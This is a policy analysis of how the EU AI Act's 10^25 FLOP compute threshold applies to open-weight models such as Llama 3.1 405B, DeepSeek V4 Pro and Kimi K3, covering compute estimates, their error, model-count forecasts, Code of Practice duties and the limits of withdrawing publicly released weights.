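The estimates for the 2024 models come from Epoch AI, which also rated its confidence in each. The other estimates use the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per training token. For the two DeepSeek V4 models and Kimi K2, the developers published both the active parameter count and the number of training tokens.

For the remaining models, the table gives a range based on 15.5 trillion tokens, as in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), to 33 trillion, as in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Developers could have used less or more data than this range assumes. The parameter counts for Qwen3.8, Hy4, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which covers only models with downloadable weights. The figures calculated with the rule of thumb exclude post-training.

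| Model | Release | Weights public | Training compute, in FLOP | Basis | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Yes | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data | High | Above |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Yes, since August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time | High | Above |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Yes | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware, predecessor and benchmarks | Low | Probably above |
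| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | Yes | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data | High | Above |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 9.7 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and assumed data | Low | Unknown, probably above |
| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | 2026 | Yes | 8.8 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 | Parameters and assumed data | Low | Unknown, probably above |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | Yes | 9.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and data | High for pre-training | Near |
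| Tencent Hy4 | 2026 | Yes | 4.7 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 | Parameters and assumed data | Low | Unknown, possibly near |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | Yes | 3.9 × 10^24 to 8.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and assumed data | Low | Unknown, probably below |
| GLM-5.3 | 2026 | Yes | 3.7 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^24 | Parameters and assumed data | Low | Unknown, probably below |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes | 3.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and data | High for pre-training | Below |
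| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | Yes | 2.5 × 10^24 | Parameters and data | High for pre-training | Below |

### The four models from 2024

Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP among recent releases from leading developers, the top models in benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It found 33, and another 22 that it believed were below the line but could not rule out. The list stops around mid-2025, so it contains none of the 2026 models in the table.

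Epoch could estimate Llama's and Nemotron's compute directly from their parameter counts and training data. Its estimates correspond to about 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama and 9 trillion for Nemotron. Llama would still be above the threshold if its estimate were three times the true figure. Nemotron would be below the threshold only if its true compute were at least around 45% lower than the estimate, which is unlikely when both inputs are known.

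Epoch based its estimate for Grok-2 on the training time, the hardware xAI had available, and statements from xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. xAI first offered the model as an online service and published the weights a year later, shortly after the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The later deadline should cover Grok-2 if xAI was already supplying it in the EU in 2024, because the deadline depends on when a provider first places a model on the market, not when it publishes the weights.

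The Mistral Large 2 estimate is the weakest. Epoch based it on the previous Mistral Large, Mistral's training hardware and the new model's benchmark scores. Epoch's figure for the previous model was also indirect, derived from the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices for chips. If Epoch's figure for Mistral Large 2 is slightly more than twice the real one, the model is below the threshold.

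Even so, training compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, so the only unknown is the amount of training data, whereas developers of closed models often disclose neither figure. Epoch gave its highest confidence rating to three of these four open-weight models, but to only nine of all 33 models.

Llama and Mistral Large 2 would not qualify for the open-source exemption even if they were below the threshold. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, and Mistral published its weights for research and non-commercial use. Under the Commission's guidelines, both kinds of restriction disqualify a model. Their providers would therefore owe the documentation duties anyway, and crossing the threshold adds only the four duties in Article 55.

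Companies that adapt these models are very unlikely to become providers themselves. To become one, a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have to use more than a third of the original compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model. Epoch also does not count fine-tuned versions of Llama separately, so its list gives a reasonable picture of how many original models are involved.

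Epoch's list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but Meta was still training it at the time. Epoch found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above the threshold. Three video models, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, are probably above it, but all three are closed.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the last 3%

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek-AI trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

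6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This puts the model about 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, equivalent to training it on one trillion more tokens. Post-training compute also counts toward the legal total, and DeepSeek did a lot of post-training.

The company first made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and working as an agent. It fine-tuned each one on examples from its field and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training rewards the better ones. Finally, it used on-policy distillation to combine the specialists' skills in a single model. That model generated its own answers and was trained to make its predictions more like the specialists'.

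If all this took more than roughly 3% as much compute as pre-training, the total would exceed the 10^25 FLOP line. The total would be about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP at 5% and 9.9 × 10^24 at 2%.

It is not entirely clear how much of the specialists' training counts. The exception for a larger model that a new model is trained to imitate may not apply, because DeepSeek built the specialists from the V4 base model as a step towards the finished model. The AI Office could reasonably count their training as work intended to improve V4's capabilities. Even if it didn't, DeepSeek would still have to count the final stage, which trains the released model.

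The rule of thumb probably also underestimates pre-training compute. It counts the arithmetic that uses the model's parameters but leaves out part of attention, the process by which a model compares each token with others in the text. Attention takes more work as the text gets longer, and the effect can be large. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as the older DeepSeek V3.2, even though V4 Pro has more active parameters. The difference comes mainly from more efficient attention. How much attention added to V4 Pro's training compute depends on how much of the training used long texts.

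V4 Pro is therefore probably slightly above the threshold, but the margin is smaller than the 30% error the Commission allows. DeepSeek could calculate 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP from its hardware records and 1.05 × 10^25 from the model's architecture, and both could be acceptable estimates of the same training. Any sharp threshold has this weakness, but it matters here because crossing the line would raise DeepSeek's duties from two to nine if V4 Pro's licence qualifies for the open-source exemption.

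DeepSeek would struggle to argue that V4 Pro is too weak for the upper tier, because its own report puts the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the best available. The same report would help the Commission designate V4 Pro as a systemic-risk model even if the model fell below the threshold.

The smaller V4 Flash shows more clearly how capable a model below the threshold can be. It uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about a quarter of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performs about as well as the closed models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks when given enough time to reason, but worse on tests of knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

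Mistral Large 4 also has 49 billion active parameters, so it would reach the line at about 34 trillion tokens. Without its token count, the model belongs in the unknown group.

### Kimi K3 and the missing number

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight release when it came out. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026 and offered it through its own apps and API the same day. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architectures, dates their release to 26 July, while Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) dates it to 27 July. Both dates are about a week before the Commission gained its enforcement powers and almost a year after the duties began to apply.

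Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, lists 104 billion activated parameters but not the number of training tokens. A model of that size reaches the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. If it used the same amount for K3, pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

K3 is more likely than V4 Pro to be above the threshold, though. To stay below it, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on no more data than K2, even though K3 came a year later and has more than three times as many active parameters. This is possible, but there is little reason to expect it when DeepSeek used more than twice as much data as K2 for a smaller model than K3. Even with K2's amount of data, post-training compute equal to about 3.4% of pre-training compute would put K3 over the threshold. With DeepSeek's 33 trillion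 tokens, K3 would be at twice the threshold before post-training.

People who tried to estimate K3's compute before the weights came out had even less information. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, written before the technical report, lists the number of active parameters as undisclosed. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, assumed 65 billion. If Moonshot used 20 trillion tokens, that assumption gives an estimate of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while the actual 104 billion gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. An error in one input can therefore put a model on the wrong side of the threshold even if the formula is accurate.

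Moonshot also said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. If this is right, K3 could gain as much from 10^25 FLOP as the older design would from 2.5 × 10^25. The law counts only the operations that a developer performs, so greater efficiency does not bring a model closer to the threshold. As a result, a model just below the threshold in 2026 can be considerably more capable than one that was just below it in 2024.

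K3's licence is also less open than some early coverage suggested. Lv described it as a modified version of the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. Willison (2026) quotes the terms, which require any company that offers models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot calls the model open-weight, not open-source. The quoted terms resemble the user limits that the Commission considers disqualifying. If they disqualify K3 from the open-source exemption, Moonshot would owe the documentation duties regardless of K3's compute, and only the Article 55 duties would depend on it.

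### The other large models of 2026

By November 2026, Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 with the same total and active parameter counts. If both come from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model and add any further training compute to its total. A developer that keeps improving an open model can therefore cross the threshold months after the first release, when many people already have copies of the earlier version.

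The next table shows how much data each model would need to reach the threshold. Artificial Analysis also rates general capability on its Progress Index, where higher is better.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 341 |
| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | 95 billion | 18 trillion | 318 |
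| Tencent Hy4 | 50.2 billion | 33 trillion | 327 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 321 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 323 |
| Step 5 Preview | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 318 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 25 billion | 67 trillion | 322 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 324 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is in almost the same position as Kimi K3 and would cross the line with only slightly more data than K2 used. Tencent's Hy4 would need about as much data as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and like V4 Pro it could cross during post-training. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would need at least 20% more data than V4 Pro. That is possible, but without evidence of such a large dataset, they are more likely to be below the line.

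DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need more than three times as much data as V4 Pro to reach the threshold, so it is very probably far below it. Yet it scores six points higher than Qwen3.8, which uses about six times as many parameters for each token and may well be above the threshold. The difference in scores is small, but it means the compute presumption could cover one open model and miss another that is at least as capable.

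The Commission could designate V4.1 Flash, though ranking high among open models would not be enough on its own. But if the Commission concluded that Qwen3.8 belongs in the upper tier because of its capabilities, it would have difficulty explaining why V4.1 Flash does not.

### How wrong an outside estimate can be

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its training data, Epoch can sometimes estimate its compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch uses models whose compute it knows to fit a curve of how scores rise with compute, then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks.

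To test this method, Epoch hid the known compute of one model at a time and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could easily have used 9 × 10^24 or 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some of the models in Epoch's test are open-weight models, and the table shows where the method would have placed them.

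| Model | Actual compute, in FLOP | Estimate from benchmarks, in FLOP | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Correct, below |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Correct, below |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Wrong, above |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Correct, above |

The error for DeepSeek-V2 was the largest, at more than four times the actual figure, but it did not change the model's tier because the model was so far below the line. The smaller error for Qwen-2.5 72B put that model in the wrong tier. A regulator who relied on benchmark scores would have required its developer, Alibaba, to meet duties that the presumption did not impose.

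The method is likely to overestimate compute for newer models, because developers keep getting better scores from the same amount of training. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores. Epoch also did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by using more computation after training. Many open models of 2026 are newer than Gemini 2.0 Pro and built to reason, so their benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether they cross the threshold.

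The factor of 2.2 applies only to the estimates in the first table that used benchmark scores. The Llama and Nemotron estimates used disclosed inputs instead. Among the four models from 2024, the error matters only for Mistral Large 2, because Epoch based part of that estimate on benchmark scores. Dividing its 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2.2 gives 9.5 × 10^24, just below the line.

For the 2026 models with ranges, the uncertainty comes from missing token counts. It would shrink considerably if each developer published that number, while better benchmarks or a more precise formula would help little.

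### How many models may cross the line

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP will probably grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 such models publicly available in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306.

Kumar and Manning expected the total computing power used for AI worldwide to grow about 4.1-fold each year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of training compute.

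The result depends heavily on the growth rate, which is partly a matter of judgement. Historical data suggested 6.3-fold annual growth, while a separate analysis of chip production and use suggested 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight.

They also warned that their forecast is not a count of models that will have EU duties. It includes models that developers may never offer in the EU, video models that may not be general-purpose, and models from before August 2025, but leaves out models that companies create by modifying existing ones.

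The forecast also does not separate open models from closed ones. At least four of the 33 models on Epoch's 2025 list have public weights. If the same share held in 2028, about 20 of the 165 models would be open, with a range of 12 to 37. This estimate is rough because a few decisions by large developers could change the share. For example, Meta could stop publishing its largest models, or several Chinese developers could cross the threshold in the same year.

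The Commission could raise the threshold to keep the number of models manageable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) considered a limit of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and gave a median forecast of about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 total could range from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Raising the limit tenfold would therefore reduce the Commission's work for only a few years.

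A higher threshold would also affect open models much more than closed ones. None of the open-weight models in the first table comes close to 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, roughly ten times as many as Moonshot used for K2. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore probably remove all of them from the presumption but keep closed models such as Grok-3, which Epoch estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, under it.

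Kumar and Manning also considered a limit that moves with the largest training run. They expected a limit set at a tenth of that run's compute to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the limit would already have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, higher than the estimate for any of the open-weight models here. A moving limit would keep the workload stable, but almost all open-weight models would be covered only if they were designated, even if they were only a few months behind the closed ones.

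### Signatories, information requests and legal status

A model's official status can be checked in the list that the Commission must publish under Article 52(6). Epoch estimates that Llama 3.1 405B is above the line, but even a good estimate does not legally place the model in the systemic-risk tier, and Meta could still argue that it is no longer among the most advanced.

The list of signatories to the Code of Practice partly shows how providers intend to comply. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the signatories as of 30 July 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X, the Musk company behind Grok, had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

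The three providers in this group with open-weight models above or probably above the line have therefore taken different approaches:

| Provider | Model | Position on the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | Signed |
| X | Grok-2 | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Did not sign |

X's partial signature covers the duties in Article 55. X has to show in another way that it complies with the documentation and copyright duties, which also apply to open models in the upper tier. Meta has to do this for all its duties and cannot rely on the Code's concessions to open models. Soares names only some of the signatories, so it is unclear from her account whether Nvidia or the Chinese developers have signed.

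The AI Office used its formal powers for the first time on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained them. It sent two sets of information requests to model providers, according to Mondaq.

The first set of questions covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. These subjects closely match the duties in Article 55, so the recipients probably include providers that the AI Office places in the upper tier. No public evidence shows whether any recipient publishes weights.

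The second set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The requests were for those summaries and for an explanation of how the companies comply with EU copyright law. Open-source providers have both duties in either tier, so a developer of open models could have received such a request even if its largest model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

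A request is an early step in an investigation, not a finding that a company has broken the law or that its model has systemic risk. But a company that ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches the duties. Poor answers can also lead the AI Office to evaluate the model.

The office has limited staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, the safety team would have more than four models per person by the end of 2028 unless it grows. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who estimates that about 35 people work on enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with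 the most capable models.

That would make sense for full evaluations, which take a lot of time and expertise, but checking whether an open model is above the threshold takes much less of both. For Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, the AI Office mainly needs the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it needs the amount of compute used in post-training, which DeepSeek should be able to calculate from its own records.

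## The objection that the threshold ignores irreversible release

A critic could object that the compute presumption uses the same figure, 10^25 FLOP, whether or not a company publishes a model's weights, even though publication is irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, nobody can delete every copy.

The objection contains three claims:

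- the Act classifies models without considering how providers release them;
- the systemic-risk duties also ignore the method of release;
- these omissions leave the public less safe.

The objection is mostly right about classification but wrong about the duties. Whether the public is less safe depends mainly on which side of the threshold an open-weight model falls. The provider of a model above it has to deal with irreversibility before release, while the Commission might not examine a model below it until thousands of people have copies.

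### Identical models above the threshold

If two companies train identical models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute presumption covers both models, even if one company sells online access and the other publishes the weights under a permissive licence. Both companies therefore have the same duties.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls this information "especially important" for planned open-source releases, because the provider may find it harder to comply after release. But the recital sets no earlier deadline for open models.

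Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must also follow its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, and finish the framework that sets their risk limits at least two weeks before release. They must give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, so the office has at least a week to read it before the model comes out.

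The signatory's report on the model itself is due by the day of release, but it can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory must send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The interim report can leave out the detailed evaluation results.

The delay does little lasting damage for the hosted model, because if the AI Office finds a serious flaw in the tests, the company can suspend access while it repeats them. By then, the downloadable model could be on thousands of computers. Allowing the delay is therefore much riskier for an open release, but the chapter makes no exception for one. Neither company needs the AI Office's permission to release its model.

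The companies have to ask the same questions when they assess the risks, but they may get different answers. Suppose each decides that its model must not help with more than 5% of the attacks in a test, and each model helps with 2% when its safeguards work and 30% after someone retrains it to ignore them. The hosting company can use the lower figure if it protects the weights from theft, does not let customers retrain the model, and has tested the safeguards against people who try to get around them. The company that releases the weights has to assume that someone will retrain a copy, so it should use 30%.

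The Code supports this distinction. It requires signatories to use safeguards that are robust enough for the way they release the model, and to leave a safety margin in case people disable those safeguards. With a result of 30%, the second company could not publish the weights. It could remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, or offer the model online while it looked for another solution.

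Suppose both models pass the assessment. Six months later, a researcher discovers that both can plan attacks on water-treatment plants when connected to a new software tool. Both companies have to reassess the risk and update their reports to the AI Office. The hosting company can block the tool for every customer that afternoon. The company that released its weights can warn users and publish a safer version, but anyone who wants to attack a water plant will keep the old one.

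The AI Office can ask either company for documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these don't settle whether the company has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The office has to request access to the hosted model but can download the open-weight one, so it may finish testing the open-weight model sooner, even though it can do less about that model once the weights are public.

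The Code is also unclear about when monitoring of an open-weight model ends. Samwald and colleagues define post-market monitoring as lasting until the provider retires the model from the market. Customers can no longer use a hosted model once a company retires it, but a company that removes its weights from a download page could argue that its monitoring has ended too, even though people are still running copies. The argument is weak, because the Code asks signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, but a clearer definition would rule it out.

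### What a withdrawal order can achieve

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Although these are formally requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

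The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal is meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is meant to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. The table applies the same meanings to models.

| Measure | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| New safeguard | Protects every account at once | Protects only copies whose users install it |
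| Restriction to vetted users | Provider closes other accounts | Limits new downloads from the provider |
| Withdrawal | Provider stops offering access | Provider stops distributing the weights, but other sites may continue |
| Recall | Provider disables the model | Provider can only ask people to delete their copies |

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, includes two cases that show the difference between restricting closed and open-weight models. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to take its closed models Claude Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's public release. The government cited a claimed jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. When Italy banned DeepSeek's app in early 2025, people could still download the model's weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere.

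Italy's data-protection authority banned the app under privacy law, so the ban did not test the AI Act. But a withdrawal request under Article 93 would have the same practical problem.

The American order also shows a disadvantage of models that someone can switch off. European organisations lost access to Fable 5 through a decision in which, as CEPS complains, Europe had no say. A hospital running its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. Irreversible release lets legitimate users keep a model when an order to withdraw it is mistaken, but it also lets attackers keep the model when the order is justified.

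A withdrawal can still reduce the harm from an open model. Companies that rent out access to the model would probably stop, and some potential attackers would not bother to look for another copy or buy the hardware to run it. The Commission can also make binding any commitments that a provider offers in talks with the AI Office. For example, a provider might commit to helping hosting platforms find and remove versions of the model that lack safeguards. That would make dangerous copies harder to find, but it would not affect the ones people already had.

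### How the law takes release into account

Lawmakers knew that the method of release matters. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* emphasises evaluation before a model first reaches the market. Together with Recital 112, these passages suggest that lawmakers meant to address irreversible release through early notice and testing, without a separate threshold for open models.

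Recitals do not create duties, but the Code turns much of their reasoning into specific measures. A provider must consider its release strategy both when it identifies risks and when it chooses safeguards, which can include keeping the weights private at first. According to a June 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, the Code suggests limiting access to vetted users and restricting the publication of weights. These measures are examples that the Code does not require in every case, but they contradict the claim that the duties ignore release.

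The Code sets the same monitoring duty for every model, but several of its example methods also work for open-weight models. A provider that can't see how people use their copies can search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of misuse. It can also pay people who report flaws, or support outside research on the model. These methods will miss private misuse, but they let the provider look for problems without waiting for a serious incident.

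The Code's security commitment ends when a provider publishes a model's weights. It also doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one people can already download, so if one company publishes a very capable model, other companies' commitments can end for their weaker models.

This makes sense as long as the public model is the better choice for an attacker, because a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker one. But a model that is worse overall could still be better at biology, for example. Samwald and colleagues do not specify how to compare two models with different strengths, so a cautious company should compare them separately for each serious risk before relaxing its security.

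The Code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that contribute to systemic risk. This refers to harm that people cannot easily undo, such as an epidemic, and not to the publication of weights. A hosted model could help cause such harm before anyone switched it off, and a harmless model would not cause it even if its release could not be undone.

The larger weakness is that few developers of the most powerful open models have signed the Code. Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai are not on the European Commission's list of signatories, and neither is Meta. The Commission notes that new signatories may take time to appear there.

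Companies that have not signed must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 if their models are in the upper tier. A company that ignored retraining or the loss of control over its copies would struggle to show that its assessment was adequate. But the Commission may have to establish that an assessment was inadequate case by case, perhaps after the company has published the weights.

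### A downloadable model just below the threshold

The threshold is hardest to defend when an open-weight model falls just below it. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a competitor offers a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP only through an online service. Both companies are outside the EU, and the downloadable model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

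| | Downloadable model, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Hosted model, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption applies | No | Yes |
| Provider must notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Duties under Articles 53 to 55 | 2 | 9 |
| Provider must assess systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Provider can switch the model off | No | Yes |

The competitor used about 22% more compute, which is less than the 30% error the Commission accepts in an estimate. The two models may be almost equally capable, and the downloadable one could be more capable if its developer trained it more efficiently. The example is realistic, since DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute is just below the threshold before post-training.

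*Beyond the Binary* warned in 2025 against rigorously scrutinizing closed models while letting developers release similarly capable open models with minimal oversight. The Act avoids this above the threshold, where open and closed models have the same duties, but it treats these two models in exactly this way.

A rough calculation shows why the difference could matter. Suppose the hosted model has a 2% chance of having a dangerous ability that its developer missed, and the downloadable model has a 1% chance. The hosting company would find and block the ability within a month, but copies of the downloadable model would remain dangerous for 24 months, until defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

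Multiplying the probability by the months of exposure gives 0.02 months for the hosted model and 0.24 months for the downloadable one. The downloadable model creates 12 times as much expected exposure, even though it is half as likely to be dangerous.

The difference shrinks if other open models catch up. If another developer would have published an equally capable model four months later, the first release adds only four months of exposure, and its figure falls to 0.04, twice that of the hosted model. If people can already download an equally capable model, the release adds almost nothing. Irreversibility therefore matters most for open models that are ahead of the others, and a compute threshold is a poor way to identify them.

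Designation doesn't clearly solve this problem either. None of the Annex XIII criteria covers whether the provider could withdraw the model or whether users could remove its safeguards, although Recital 110 treats release strategy and removable guardrails as relevant to risk. The Commission could consider these facts in its overall assessment, but it would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

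### When designation comes after release

Suppose the company publishes its 9 × 10^24 FLOP model on 1 March. It has no duty to tell the Commission in advance, so officials learn of the model when it is released. In April, researchers report that it is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial software. The scientific panel alerts the Commission in May. The Commission designates the model on 1 September, so the systemic-risk duties begin six months after the weights became public.

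The table shows how much some of the main safety measures can achieve at that point.

| Measure | Before release | After a late designation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Affects every copy | Helps only if the company trains a new model |
| Evaluate the model | Can delay or prevent release | Can help defenders prepare |
| Keep the weights private | Prevents public copies if security holds | Too late |
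| Protect the weights from theft | Prevents an early leak | Pointless for the public version |
| Track serious incidents | Company can set up reporting channels | Still useful, but information is incomplete |
| Document training and testing for the AI Office | Supports early scrutiny | Still useful |

Late designation rules out some of the most effective safeguards, such as filtering the training data, which nobody can do once a model is public. Tse and colleagues cite research in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining much better than models whose developers added safeguards afterwards. Filtering is not a complete defence, because a user can give the model the missing information while using it.

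If the model already had high-impact capabilities in March, the systemic-risk duties may have applied even without a designation, so the company might have broken the law by releasing it untested. The possibility of a fine gives developers of efficient models a reason to check before release, but a weak one if they cannot tell how capable a model must be for the duties to apply and have no duty to notify the Commission.

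The Commission may also be able to act without designating the model. Article 93 lets it ask "providers" to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and this part of the article does not mention systemic risk. On that wording, the Commission could ask the company in May, rather than September, to stop distributing the weights. That would prevent several months of official downloads, though the first copies would have been public since March.

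Designation is still worthwhile because it would require the company to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and give the AI Office information about its training. Operators of water plants and power stations could use the evaluation results to decide which flaws to fix first. These measures help society cope with the model, but they do not give the company back control of it.

### Three proposals for irreversible releases

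In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues propose treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They consider the setting in which people use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

Publishing a model's weights makes its use harder to control, and more people can misuse it. A capability that is acceptable in a monitored service can therefore be unacceptable in a downloadable model. Developers should also judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could retrain it to do, even if the published version refuses.

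The framework sorts models into three zones. If even modified versions of a model pose an acceptable risk, the model is in the green zone and its developer can publish the weights. The developer of a yellow-zone model should restrict or stage the release, for example by starting with vetted researchers or an online service. The developer of a red-zone model should not release it until they have reassessed it.

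Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access, and Z.ai published the weights last. Yet GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits at low cost. Staging a release gives the developer time to find problems and defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the final model less capable.

Capability thresholds would suit the example of the two companies better than a compute threshold, because they could place stricter rules on the downloadable model even if it used no more compute. However, the framework sets no numerical limits and leaves developers to judge their own models. To use it in law, the Commission would need a test and a passing score for each serious danger, and someone would have to test every model that might fail. Compute is less informative, but a developer can estimate it before training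 begins.

Adjusting a threshold for how well society can cope would also be difficult. A country with well-protected hospitals might tolerate a model that would cause serious harm elsewhere, but anyone in either country can download the same file. A limit for a worldwide release would therefore have to protect the less prepared country. On the other hand, the framework would require only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and users for most weaker models, those well below the frontier.

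The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, would make access depend on how much evidence of safety a developer provides. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* calls for minimal restrictions on low-risk models and progressively stronger evidence for more advanced ones. Government safety institutes would lead the work on risk thresholds and tests.

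Some frontier models could be available only to approved researchers. They would either download the weights after a check, as medical researchers apply for data from UK Biobank, or use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that keeps the weights out of reach. A download allows more kinds of research, but a single researcher could make the weights public by uploading them. Access to a sandbox is easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

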